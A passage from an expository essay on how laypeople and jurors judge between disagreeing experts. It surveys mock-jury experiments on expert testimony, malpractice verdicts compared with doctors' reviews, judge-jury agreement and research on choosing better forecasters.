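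Legal professionals did no better. Kovera and McAuliff asked judges whether they would admit testimony about research of this kind, and the quality of the research made no difference to their answers. Of the attorneys who read the same materials, 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, however good the research was. They also questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Judges and attorneys are well educated and used to weighing arguments, so their poor performance probably came from a lack of training in research methods.

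People do notice some cruder signs of quality, such as sample size. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave people short criminal cases in which a lawyer cited a study of human memory to cast doubt on the evidence. The study had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. There were two experiments, each with about 90 laypeople. Laypeople's average confidence in the findings, out of 100, was 53 for small studies and 68 for large ones in the first experiment, and 54 and 65 in the second. The gap was larger among people with doctorates, whose averages were 43 and 70 in the first experiment and 50 and 73 in the second.

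The laypeople gave no extra credit to a replication, which repeats an earlier study, or to a meta-analysis, which combines many studies. People with doctorates rated both somewhat higher than a single new study. Neither group gave significantly more credit to preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. The researchers had explained these terms and checked that participants understood them.

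None of these differences affected how guilty people thought the suspect was, even among those with doctorates. Average guilt ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, and people who trusted the research more did not give clearly lower ratings. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because a study about memory in general is weak evidence of whether one particular witness remembered correctly. But the result means that a juror can recognise the better evidence without acting on it. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* similarly reports that jury-eligible participants rated research-based testimony as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but that their verdicts did not consistently follow those ratings.

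### Credentials, knowledge and clear explanations

When testimony is too hard to follow, jurors may rely on the expert's credentials instead. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused a man's illness. They varied the complexity of the testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Stronger credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on what the expert said.

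As with the hard mathematics questions, the experts' reasons had the least influence when listeners most needed help. The experiment measured persuasion, so it does not show whether jurors who relied on credentials were right more often.

*Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) tested whether jurors respond to how knowledgeable an expert appears on the stand. In five-minute videos, real forensic psychologists testified that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again, using one of two scripts that differed in the expert's credentials, clarity, experience and familiarity with the case. The 136 students rated the more knowledgeable expert's knowledge at 39.8 out of 50 and the other's at 36.0. But hearing the more knowledgeable expert made them no more likely to agree that the murderer was dangerous or to recommend the death penalty. They also liked that expert less (35.6 against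 39.6), possibly because a scripted remark about never having been wrong sounded arrogant.

Each student saw only one expert, and both versions of the expert seemed fairly knowledgeable. Jurors may assume that anyone the court accepts as an expert knows enough. If they could compare two experts side by side, they might notice more easily that one knew more, and find that harder to ignore.

Larger and more concrete differences between experts do affect persuasion. Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, used a similar sentencing hearing in two experiments with 456 people and added three pages of further questioning. The better expert had 14 years of relevant experience, had interviewed the defendant for 15 hours and had been right in 90 to 94% of tested assessments. The weaker one had no specialist experience, had spent half an hour with the defendant and had never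 been tested. Participants found the weaker expert's evidence less persuasive. They also found unfriendly experts less persuasive, whether the evidence was good or bad. Participants could recognize most of the signs of quality from the expert's record and methods without understanding psychology.

How clearly experts explain the evidence also affects at least how expert they seem. In three experiments reported in *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025), 1,853 people read about a murder trial in which one expert matched DNA from a car door to the defendant. Participants thought an expert with a doctorate knew more than one with a bachelor's degree, but the degree did not significantly change their verdicts. Each extra point of satisfaction with the expert's explanation, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 44 to 88% higher odds of a guilty vote.

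People who already thought the defendant guilty may have been easier to satisfy, so that link does not show that good explanations cause guilty votes. In the third experiment, Gittings and colleagues therefore rewrote the explanation in a hesitant, casual style but kept its essential content. Satisfaction with the explanation fell from 6.06 to 5.67 and the expert seemed less knowledgeable, but verdicts did not change significantly overall. This somewhat supports Levy's and Grundmann's worry about delivery, though the effect was small and participants only read the testimony.

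Admitting the possibility of error can help or hurt an expert. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes three experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer with videotaped criminal trials. When the expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors, jurors gave less weight to bite-mark evidence but found fingerprint evidence more credible. Schweitzer suggested that jurors already trusted fingerprints more. The expert's experience also seemed to influence jurors more than scientific validation of the method did, although it did not appear to affect their verdicts.

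### Cross-examination and opposing experts

Cross-examination should help most when a lawyer can point to a flaw that jurors would otherwise miss. In the research Kovera reviews, scientifically informed questioning helped jurors recognise that a study had no control group, but not that a study failed to measure what it was supposed to measure or that a psychological test gave unreliable results. Questioning may work better when the flaw is easy to explain. Lawyers also need to know what to ask, and the attorneys in Kovera's research rarely planned to ask about flaws in the study's design.

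Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert, who knows what to ask about research, helps jurors tell sound research from flawed. In their written trial, a defence expert described either sound or flawed research. Some jurors read no testimony from a prosecution expert, some read standard testimony from one, and some read testimony that addressed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read either kind of opposing testimony returned more guilty verdicts, so they gave the defence expert less weight, but they did so whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed. The opposing testimony made jurors more sceptical but no better at telling sound research from flawed, even when it addressed the methods that differed between the two.

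In a later experiment, Levett and Kovera found a likely reason. The disagreement itself made jurors doubt that the research was generally accepted among scientists, and they then doubted both experts' testimony. That inference is reasonable if experts seldom disagree about good research, but less so in court, where each side can look for an expert who will support it. In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett then investigated why the safeguard failed, using several sets of trial materials.

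One change did make jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research. Jones and Kovera had the opposing expert use a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the other expert's study and explain why each one undermined its conclusion. It may not be enough to say that the other side is mistaken, as with the children who could not explain what was wrong with the stamp collector's lost €10. A patient might learn more from a radiologist who marks the disputed feature on the scan and shows how it would look if the other reading were correct.

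### A stronger expert against a weaker one

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) came closest to testing a choice between two experts. Its 192 participants, all students, formed 32 juries of six and listened to a trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on exposure to PCBs at work. The man's expert described a study that linked PCBs to cancer in rats, and the company's expert described one that found no link.

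The stronger of the two studies had a control group, gave the rats PCBs in a realistic way and had passed peer review. The other had none of these advantages. Half of the juries heard the stronger study from the man's expert and half from the company's. The experts had similar credentials, fees and histories of testifying, so jurors could not use these to tell which study was better. Salerno and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the stronger study.

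Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. Each juror gave a private verdict before and after the jury deliberated. Salerno and colleagues combined verdict and confidence on a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one). Jurors who heard about the flaws averaged 16.3 before deliberation and 17.5 after it, compared with 15.3 and 16.5 for the others. All four averages were above the midpoint of 11.5, so jurors leaned towards the stronger expert even when nobody had pointed out the flaws, although the averages do not show what share of jurors chose correctly.

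The table shows how credible jurors found each expert, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Stronger expert, before | Weaker expert, before | Stronger expert, after | Weaker expert, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer pointed out the flaws | 4.52 | 4.45 | 5.07 | 3.52 |
| Lawyer did not | 4.64 | 4.88 | 4.76 | 4.36 |

Before deliberating, even jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally. Afterwards, they trusted the stronger expert more and the weaker one less. This change indicates sensitivity rather than scepticism, which would have lowered both ratings. Jurors may have needed one another's help to work out why the flaws mattered.

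Deliberation had less consistent effects when the lawyer attacked only the expert's credentials, pay and past testimony. Half the members of each jury had earlier scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard, and half had scored low. The low scorers tended to become less accurate during these deliberations, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

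The juries did worse as groups than their members did privately. Only 13 of the 32 juries (41%) agreed unanimously on the accurate verdict. About a fifth failed to agree within half an hour, which implies that 12 or 13 sided unanimously with the weaker expert. So juries that reached a verdict apparently did little better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the students' high average scores on their private verdicts after deliberation, unless many of them privately rejected a verdict they had just agreed to.

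About 80% of the jurors' comments on the experts concerned the research, and 14% concerned outward signs such as credentials and pay. Juries that spent a larger share of their comments on outward signs were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. The two experts were so similar in these respects that the signs could not have helped anyone identify the better study. Salerno and colleagues suggest that citing these signs helped jurors who already favoured the stronger expert to persuade others who found the research hard to follow. The result comes from 32 juries and only just reached statistical significance, so it may not hold up. Even if it does, the same remarks could help a persuasive juror lead a group to the wrong verdict.

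A smaller experiment suggests that deliberation can help without such guidance from a lawyer. According to the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), 55 students heard a civil trial with one good and one poor expert, and half heard no cross-examination. After deliberation, their judgments moved towards the better expert. The shift was larger among students who enjoy hard thinking less, especially without cross-examination. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, similar people's judgments tended to get worse when lawyers attacked only the experts themselves. Perhaps those attacks were easier to discuss than the research, but with only 55 students in the smaller experiment, the difference could also be chance.

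### Court-appointed experts

A court can also appoint its own expert. Jurors have less reason to think this person is working for one side, so they may take the testimony more seriously than another opinion from a paid witness. But for a juror who cannot assess the research, the court's expert provides a third opinion, like the third radiologist's, which is worth following only if it is reliable enough.

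A neutral expert appointed by the court might make jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence by explaining the flaws in one study. If the expert simply endorses a side, jurors might adopt that opinion in place of their own judgment, and they would then be right only as often as the expert. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to have the expert sometimes defend the flawed study. If jurors followed the expert just as readily in those trials, they would be deferring to the expert's court appointment rather than judging the evidence.

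### How close these trials come to sincere disagreement

An expert who forgot to include a control group in a study may firmly believe the result and present it in good faith. According to *Limited not lazy*, concerns about expert evidence are mainly about opinions that experts sincerely hold but that are wrong or not reliable enough. In this respect, mock trials are more like the dispute between two radiologists than Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments are, because in those experiments one adviser knew the right answer and argued against it.

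Jurors may doubt that opposing experts disagree honestly, because they know that each side chose and paid its own. In Salerno and colleagues' juries, 97 of the 229 comments about outward signs of an expert's trustworthiness concerned pay or how often the expert testified for one side. Another 36 comments rejected these as reasons for distrust, sometimes because both experts had been paid. Patients whose doctors disagree usually have less reason to be suspicious, so mock trials may exaggerate how quickly disagreement makes people distrust both experts.

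The measure of accuracy is also indirect. Salerno and colleagues scored jurors on whether they followed the better evidence. They could not score them on whether PCBs cause colon cancer, because the stronger study supported a link in half of the trials and contradicted it in the other half. Following the better evidence is usually the best way to reach the truth, but a badly designed study can have a correct conclusion and a good one can be wrong by chance.

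A verdict also depends on more than which expert a juror believes. In a criminal trial, a juror may accept everything a defence expert says about memory and still convict because of other evidence. Salerno and colleagues reduced this problem by making clear that the company had exposed the man to PCBs, so that the verdict depended mainly on the science. Even so, a juror in a civil case who finds both experts equally convincing should decide against the person suing, who has the burden of proof. Asking jurors directly which expert is right, and how sure they are, would separate their judgment of the science from their view of what the law requires.

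## Real verdicts compared with specialists' reviews

Salerno and colleagues could score mock jurors only on whether they followed the better study. Medical negligence trials allow a more direct check on real juries. The patient's expert usually testifies that the doctor's treatment was substandard, and the doctor's expert defends it. Insurers and researchers have asked other doctors to rate some of the same cases, and their ratings are a rough standard for judging the verdicts.

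### How verdicts compare with the ratings

The most widely cited comparison, by Taragin and colleagues (1992), used 8,231 closed claims from one insurer in New Jersey. Doctors advising the insurer rated each claim as defensible, indefensible or unclear when it arrived (Peters 2002, *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law*). Farber and White studied 465 claims, using an insurer's private reviews.

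Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, trained doctors from the relevant specialties to review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers spent an average of 1.6 hours on each claim and rated the evidence that a medical error caused the injury from 1 (little or no evidence) to 6 (virtually certain evidence). The researchers counted a rating of 4 or more as an error.

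Peters later combined three decades of research in *Doctors & Juries* (2007). The last row of the table gives his overall figures, as summarised in ABA Journal's *Opening Statements*. All the figures show the share of trials the doctor won.

| Source of the cases | Weak evidence of negligence | Unclear | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey insurer | 79% | 70% | 58% |
| Farber and White's claims | 13 of 13 | 9 of 11 | 2 of 4 |
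| Five insurers | 91% | – | 57% |
| Three decades of research | 80–90% | 70–80% | 50% |

In every row, doctors won more often when the evidence against them was weaker, so verdicts were related to how other doctors rated the care. But doctors still won about half of the cases that reviewers thought they should lose.

Studdert and colleagues' reviewers found an error in 91 of the claims that went to a verdict and no error in 117. Patients won 39 of the claims with an error and 11 of those without, so the verdict matched the review in 145 of 208 trials, or 70%. If every verdict had favored the doctor, 56% would have matched. Another count in the same paper lists 45 wins for patients instead of 50, so the 70% could be off by two or three percentage points. The paper's better-known figure of 73% covers all claims, most of which never reached a verdict.

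The studies had different mixes of strong and weak cases, so one way to compare them is to average the juries' success rates on the two kinds. This average is 67% for the five insurers, about 60% for the New Jersey insurer and 65 to 70% for Peters's overall figures. Always siding with the doctor would average 50%.

Juries appear to have done better when one fact mattered a great deal. Daniels and Andrews examined 23 cases about the alleged misuse of oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions during labour. Patients won 14 of the 16 cases in which the court heard evidence of a contraindication (a specific reason not to give the drug) and lost six of the other seven. A juror can probably grasp a contraindication without understanding the rest of the medicine. However, nobody compared these verdicts with an independent review, so the study shows that juries followed this evidence, but not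 whether the evidence was right.

### Fallible reviewers

Studdert and colleagues had a second doctor review 148 of the claims without knowing what the first had decided. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On whether there had been an error, kappa was 0.63 overall, 0.80 for surgery and 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. Since reviewers found errors in about 63% of claims, two reviewers must have agreed on roughly 83% of claims overall and 73% of those about diagnosis. Peters (2007), in *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements*, puts the usual rate of disagreement between experts at 25 to 30%.

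Random mistakes by reviewers make juries look less accurate than they are. Suppose two reviewers are equally accurate, make independent mistakes and agree on 83% of claims. Each is then right about 91% of the time. If a jury agrees with one of them on 70% of claims, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, it is right about 75% of the time. If the reviewers agreed with each other on only 73% of claims, the same 70% match would mean the jury was right about 80% of the time.

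Other weaknesses in the reviews make juries look better. Studdert and colleagues' reviewers could see from the files who had won, although the researchers told them to ignore it. If knowing the verdict led them to change 10 of the 208 ratings to fit it, unbiased reviews would have matched only 65% of verdicts. Verdicts matched the ratings less often in New Jersey, where reviewers rated claims before any trial. Not knowing the verdicts could explain the difference, but those reviewers also had less information. Reviewers and jurors may also make the same mistake because they rely on the same incomplete medical records.

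Doctors are also reluctant to blame other doctors. Peters cites research in which doctors read about cases that a panel of senior colleagues had judged clearly negligent, and only 30% said the patient should receive compensation. Some of the claims that reviewers rated as weak may therefore have been strong. Doctors won nearly all the trials in this group, so correcting the ratings would probably turn more apparently correct verdicts into mistakes than the reverse.

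Studdert and colleagues' reviewers also answered a slightly different question from the jury's. They looked for medical error, whereas juries decide whether there was negligence, and a reasonably careful doctor can make an error. A jury that clears such a doctor is right, but its verdict counts as wrong in the comparison. This makes juries look less accurate, though probably not by much, since Studdert and colleagues say that even experts struggle to explain the difference between error and negligence.

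### The burden of proof and other advantages for doctors

A patient who sues must show that negligence is more likely than not, and Peters thinks jurors who cannot choose between the experts do find for the doctor.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the juries in Studdert and colleagues' trials were undecided equally often whether or not there had been a medical error, and always found for the doctor when undecided. Suppose also that the juries that reached a view were right equally often in both kinds of trial. The verdicts then imply that juries were undecided in 48% of trials and right in 82% of the rest. If they had tossed a coin when undecided, they would have been right in 67% of all trials instead of 70%.

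On these assumptions, the burden of proof raised the juries' overall score by only about three points, because slightly more than half of the trials involved no error. It had a much larger effect on the kind of mistake they made. With coin tosses, patients would have won about two-thirds of the trials where there had been an error and about a third of those where there had not. They actually won 43% and 9%, respectively.

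Doctors have other advantages that would produce the same pattern. Their lawyers tend to have more experience with malpractice cases, and they find it easier to recruit expert witnesses. Jurors may also start out on the doctor's side. In one survey Peters cites, a third of potential jurors thought that people who sue doctors are looking for easy money. *Doctors & Juries* concludes that doctors and their paid experts are better than patients and their experts at winning verdicts that independent reviewers disagree with. These advantages make juries look worse when the patient's case is strong and better when it is weak. The verdicts alone cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the burden of proof and how much from skilled lawyers or sympathy.

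Patients also lose most of these cases in Japan, where judges decide them without a jury. They won 24.2% of 4,734 judgments between 2006 and 2021, according to *Characteristics and trends of medical malpractice claims in Japan*. Patients' low success rate in American trials (21% in Studdert and colleagues' sample) is therefore weak evidence that jurors trust doctors too much.

### Which cases reach a jury

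Most malpractice claims end without a trial. Only 15% of the claims Studdert and colleagues studied ended in a verdict. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) examined 6,779 American claims, of which 65.9% were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed and 22.8% were settled.

Insurers usually settle the clearest cases against doctors. Peters estimates that patients receive a settlement in 85 to 90% of strong claims, 40 to 65% of uncertain ones and 10 to 20% of weak ones. By contrast, a 1996 Harvard study of New York hospitals found no link between negligence and payment. Peters thinks the study had too few cases to detect a link, and notes that it counted a case as free of negligence whenever its two reviewers disagreed.

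When an insurer takes an apparently strong claim to trial, it may know something in the doctor's favour that the reviewer missed or gave little weight. Trials therefore leave out many easy cases, and juries would probably match the reviewers more often if they decided every claim, though the improvement might be small. Among the claims in Studdert and colleagues' sample that ended without a verdict, the decision whether to pay matched the review in 73%, compared with 70% of verdicts. Insurers and lawyers were only slightly closer to the reviewers than juries were, even though they had expert advice and an easier set of cases. But they were partly trying to predict what a jury would do, and the comparison counts even a token payment as a success for the patient.

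The hard cases may be more relevant to someone facing two sincere experts, because honest experts also disagree more often about hard questions.

### Paid witnesses and jurors' reactions

Because each side picks its own paid experts, a jury may hear one doctor for each side even if nearly all specialists would agree with one of them. This hides the balance of opinion in the field and probably makes juries less accurate. But it also makes some court disputes about questions that most specialists would find easy, and a witness who stretches the evidence may be easier to catch than one who is honestly mistaken. The comparisons with medical reviews do not show which effect is larger.

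Jurors seem to notice that witnesses are paid. Peters describes an American Bar Association study of four extremely complex trials in which jurors recognised conflicts between experts and rejected those who seemed most like "hired guns". They gave the most weight to experts whose testimony was easiest to understand and to those with a personal connection to the parties, such as the doctor who had treated the patient. A treating doctor may know more about the case, but may also have a reason to defend the treatment. Clear testimony is useful if it lets jurors check the reasoning, but mistaken experts can also testify clearly.

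Jurors in these trials varied widely in how much they understood. The most capable jurors led the discussion and explained the evidence and the law to the others, which might help explain why mock jurors in Salerno and colleagues' experiment rated the two experts more accurately after deliberating. In other research, interviews with jurors from a complicated competition case suggested that they had struggled with economists' testimony about ideas such as market power.

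### Agreement between judges and juries

Several studies have compared juries with the judge who heard the same trial. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel reported how judges in the 1950s said they would have decided cases that went to a jury. Judge and jury favoured the same side in 78% of about 4,000 civil trials. The jury alone favoured the person suing in 12%, and the judge alone did so in 10%.

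Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated part of this work with more than 300 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Judges wrote down the verdict they would have given before they heard the jury's. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, analysed the 290 trials in which the jury reached a verdict:

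| | Jury convicted | Jury acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have convicted | 64.1% | 17.6% |
| Judge would have acquitted | 5.5% | 12.8% |

Judges and juries agreed in 77% of trials, compared with 80% of Kalven and Zeisel's criminal trials. This is less impressive than it sounds, because judges and juries who convicted at the same rates but ignored the evidence would have agreed 62% of the time. Juries that convicted every defendant would have agreed with the judge in 82% of the trials.

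Spencer used the agreement rate to estimate how often juries were right, without assuming that the judge was always right. If judges and juries are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, agreement in 77% of trials implies that each is right in about 87%. The 87% figure is probably too high, because judge and jury hear the same evidence, so the same misleading witness can persuade both. It is also too high for juries if judges are more accurate than they are.

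Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complex evidence or law explained the disagreements between judges and juries. Judges mostly needed less evidence to convict. According to *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010), Kalven and Zeisel thought that when the evidence is close, jurors feel free to follow values outside the law. Heuer and Penrod studied 160 civil and criminal trials and found a lower agreement rate of 63%, but the rate did not depend on the trial's complexity.

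These findings count against the idea that judges understand complex evidence and jurors do not. As Peters acknowledges, though, it is possible that neither does. Judges are usually novices in medicine and science too, and those in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment were no more willing to admit sound research than flawed research. Many criminal trials also depend on whether a witness is lying or what a defendant intended, so agreement between judge and jury on the verdict may be weak evidence of how well either would choose between two experts.

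## Choosing between forecasters

Comparisons between verdicts and medical reviews depend on reviewers who can be wrong, but forecasts can be checked against what happens. If two economists disagree about whether unemployment will fall next month, the official figure shows which was right, and so whether a novice chose correctly between them. Forecasting tournaments also reward accuracy, so participants have little reason to say anything they don't believe.

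A single outcome can make the worse forecaster look better. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. The second forecaster will be closer whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over many such events, the first forecaster averages 0.24 and the second 0.25 (lower is better). Luck therefore matters much more when a novice tries to pick the better forecast on one question than when they try to pick the better forecaster over many.

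### Judging forecasters by their reasons

A novice with no record to go on can read the forecasters' explanations. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared explanations like these with what later happened. Their main data come from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In its last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's explanations from 1 to 5 without seeing the accompanying probabilities. The analysis covered 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations, as well as a later experiment in which about 3,100 people forecast 24 questions and rated how helpful they found one another's explanations.

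The tournament raters' judgments are only indirect evidence about how novices choose between experts, because the raters had already forecast the same questions and judged one explanation at a time. Karvetski and colleagues also used an AI model, GPT-4o, to check each explanation for 60 patterns, such as the use of statistics from past cases, and combined the results in a formula fitted to earlier forecasts.

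The table converts the reported correlations with accuracy into the chance that the higher-scoring of two forecasts, or of two forecasters, is also the more accurate. These chances are approximate because the conversion assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

| Basis for choosing | Finds the better forecast | Finds the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings, tournament | 52% | 63% |
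| Readers' ratings, later experiment | 56% | 61% |
| AI model's scores, tournament | 57% | 67% |
| AI model's scores, later experiment | 55% | 65% |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 54% | 75% |

Readers' ratings of explanations were little help in picking the better of two forecasts. They were more useful for picking the better forecaster, but only when averaged over at least ten explanations per forecaster and at least three readers per explanation. A single reader would do worse, because in the tournament two readers' ratings of the same explanations had an average correlation of only 0.33.

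The tournament's readers rated long explanations much higher, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. When Karvetski and colleagues considered all the patterns together, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, yet it hardly affected the ratings. The ratings also distinguished the weakest forecasts from the rest better than they distinguished good forecasts from one another. Reading experts' reasons may therefore help a novice avoid a plainly weak expert, but it helps less when both experts are competent.

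Explanations contain more information than readers seem to use. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, trained programs to tell the 500 best forecasters on a public website from the 500 worst by their writing alone. The programs were right about 70% of the time. The better forecasters expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often and wrote more about past events. When a program ranked people by only the first explanation they wrote, about 70% of its top 50 were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast did slightly worse, at 64%.

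Better forecasters sound less sure overall, but when Zong and colleagues compared financial analysts' good forecasts with the same analysts' bad ones, the bad ones contained more uncertain statements. So a person may be more likely to be right when they sound surer than usual. A novice who has read only one forecast from each of two people cannot tell whether a difference in confidence reflects how the two people usually sound or how sure they are of these particular forecasts.

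### Track records

A forecaster's past results are a better guide than their writing. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) report in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that forecasters with a record of high accuracy tend to maintain it. In the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues analysed, accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next. Some of this correlation reflects diligence, because the score also rewarded answering more questions. As the table shows, a good previous season was a much weaker guide to any one forecast, although those comparisons include forecasts that barely differed.

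Building a useful record takes many questions. Suppose one forecaster is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and another about 70%, and their errors are independent. By the two-expert formula, the better one is right in 63% of their disputes. After both have answered the same 10 questions, the better one has about a 70% chance of being ahead, counting a tie as half. A novice who then follows whoever is ahead will be right in 55% of later disputes. After 100 questions, the better forecaster is ahead 95% of the time, and the novice will be right in 62% of later disputes.

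People use advisers' track records when they can see them. In experiments with perception and general knowledge questions, when participants learned whether their advisers had been right, they overwhelmingly chose accurate advisers over ones who tended to agree with them. Without this feedback, participants could still tell good advisers from bad ones to some extent, but they leaned towards those who shared their opinions.

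Laypeople may also judge a forecaster's record in a questionable way. Suppose one forecaster predicts that Smith will win an election by 9 points, another predicts that Jones will win by 1, and Smith wins by 3. Laypeople tend to prefer the forecaster who named the winner, although the other was closer to the result. This makes sense for someone who only needs to know who will win, but the forecaster with the smaller errors may well predict the next election better.

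### Fame, credentials and spectacular successes

Many people pay for forecasts without asking about the forecaster's record. In *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong argued that people will keep paying for seers no matter how much evidence there is that seers do not exist. He thought that expertise beyond a fairly low level does little to improve forecasts of change, so he advised clients to hire cheap experts instead of eminent ones.

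The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' predictions about politics and economics over many years. According to the Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, he claimed in 2005 that most experts did little better than chance and no better than dilettantes. Experts who tended to weigh one consideration against another were less overconfident than their colleagues (a correlation of 0.37) and received less public attention (0.28). Tetlock suggested that overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. A novice who picks the commentator they have heard of may therefore be picking the more overconfident one.

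Denrell and Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that one spectacular success can be a sign of poor judgment. Forecasters who largely ignore the evidence make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one happens.

Suppose the stock market crashes in one year out of 20. A careful analyst predicts a crash before 30% of crashes and in 2% of other years. A reckless analyst tosses a coin each year to decide whether to predict one. If exactly one of them predicted the last crash, there is a 70% chance that it was the reckless one, even though the careful analyst is right in about 95% of all years and the reckless one in only half. Denrell and Fang examined economists' published forecasts and found that the economists who had most often been right about extreme outcomes had poor records overall. Statisticians call a related problem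 the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after disasters, forecasters benefit from exaggerating the risk of disaster.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) found that academic credentials were no better a guide to accuracy. They asked 208 academic experts, mostly economists and psychologists, to predict how hard people would work at an online task under 15 different incentives, from payments to comparisons with other workers. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. Experts who had written about a particular incentive were no better at predicting its effect. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better, so a novice who asked one of them whom to trust might have got bad advice.

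People's answers to a trial question predicted their accuracy better than their CVs did. Those who accurately predicted the effect of one simple payment tended to be more accurate about the other incentives too, although the link was weaker among experts than among non-experts. Using measures like this one, together with effort and confidence, DellaVigna and Pope could select a group, made up of a fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, whose forecasts were 15% more accurate than the experts'. A novice could likewise ask two experts a question whose answer the novice knows but they don't.

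A novice may also have to choose between a specialist and a "superforecaster", a generalist with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a literature review, found surprisingly few studies that compare the two, and concluded that the generalists' advantage is smaller than people often say. The popular claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30% came from comparing an elaborate weighted average of many forecasters' answers with a market in which analysts traded predictions. When the forecasters used a market too, the two groups did about equally well. The only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters.

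### Novices' own forecasts of research results

A novice's own judgment can also help settle a dispute if it is good enough. DellaVigna and Pope's non-experts were less accurate than the experts at predicting how much work each incentive would produce, and the online workers were much less accurate. But the non-experts were just as good at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. In every group, the average person's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one, which corresponds to ranking roughly 64% of pairs correctly. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the online workers' forecasts, the correlation rose to 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts.

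If two economists disagree about which of two incentives works better, a layperson's opinion might be about as good as a third economist's. But the layperson would probably be right in fewer than 64% of such disputes, because the pairs that economists disagree about are likely to be harder than average.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 German economics professors and a representative sample of the public to forecast the results of a survey experiment. The experiment measured the share of Germans who wanted higher school spending. One group of respondents learned how much the state already spends per pupil, another could click to find out, and a third received no information.

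| Group in the experiment | Actual support | Professors' forecast | Public's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could look it up | 72% | 53% | 40% |

On average, the professors put the three groups in the right order and the public did not. Education economists forecast no better than the other professors, so the professors' advantage did not come from specialised knowledge. This fits Armstrong's view that a moderate amount of expertise helps and more adds little. Members of the public who felt certain were more accurate than those who didn't, but certainty made no difference among the professors, so it would not have helped someone choose between two of them.

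More information did not always help the public. Those who searched online or said they knew of related studies were less accurate than others. Grewenig and colleagues told another group that 78% of people had supported higher spending in a similar survey the year before. That figure was almost exactly right for people who received no information, but the group's average forecast of those people's support rose only from 47% to 53%.

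Laypeople have done somewhat better at judging whether published findings are sound. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers gave 233 people plain-language descriptions of 27 findings and asked which had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. Participants who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who also learned how strong the original evidence was. The task resembles choosing between a researcher who defends a finding and a critic who doubts it, except that participants heard from neither.

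### When people will not follow experts

Good forecasters don't help novices who ignore them. In November 2020, Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva asked 3,000 Americans whether unemployment and inflation would rise or fall, with a chance to win $10 for a correct answer (*I know best*, 2024). They then asked some participants whether they would switch if at least 90% of a group of economists from institutions such as the Federal Reserve and the World Bank gave the opposite answer. The economists answered for themselves and had the same incentives, so participants had no reason to suspect them of lying.

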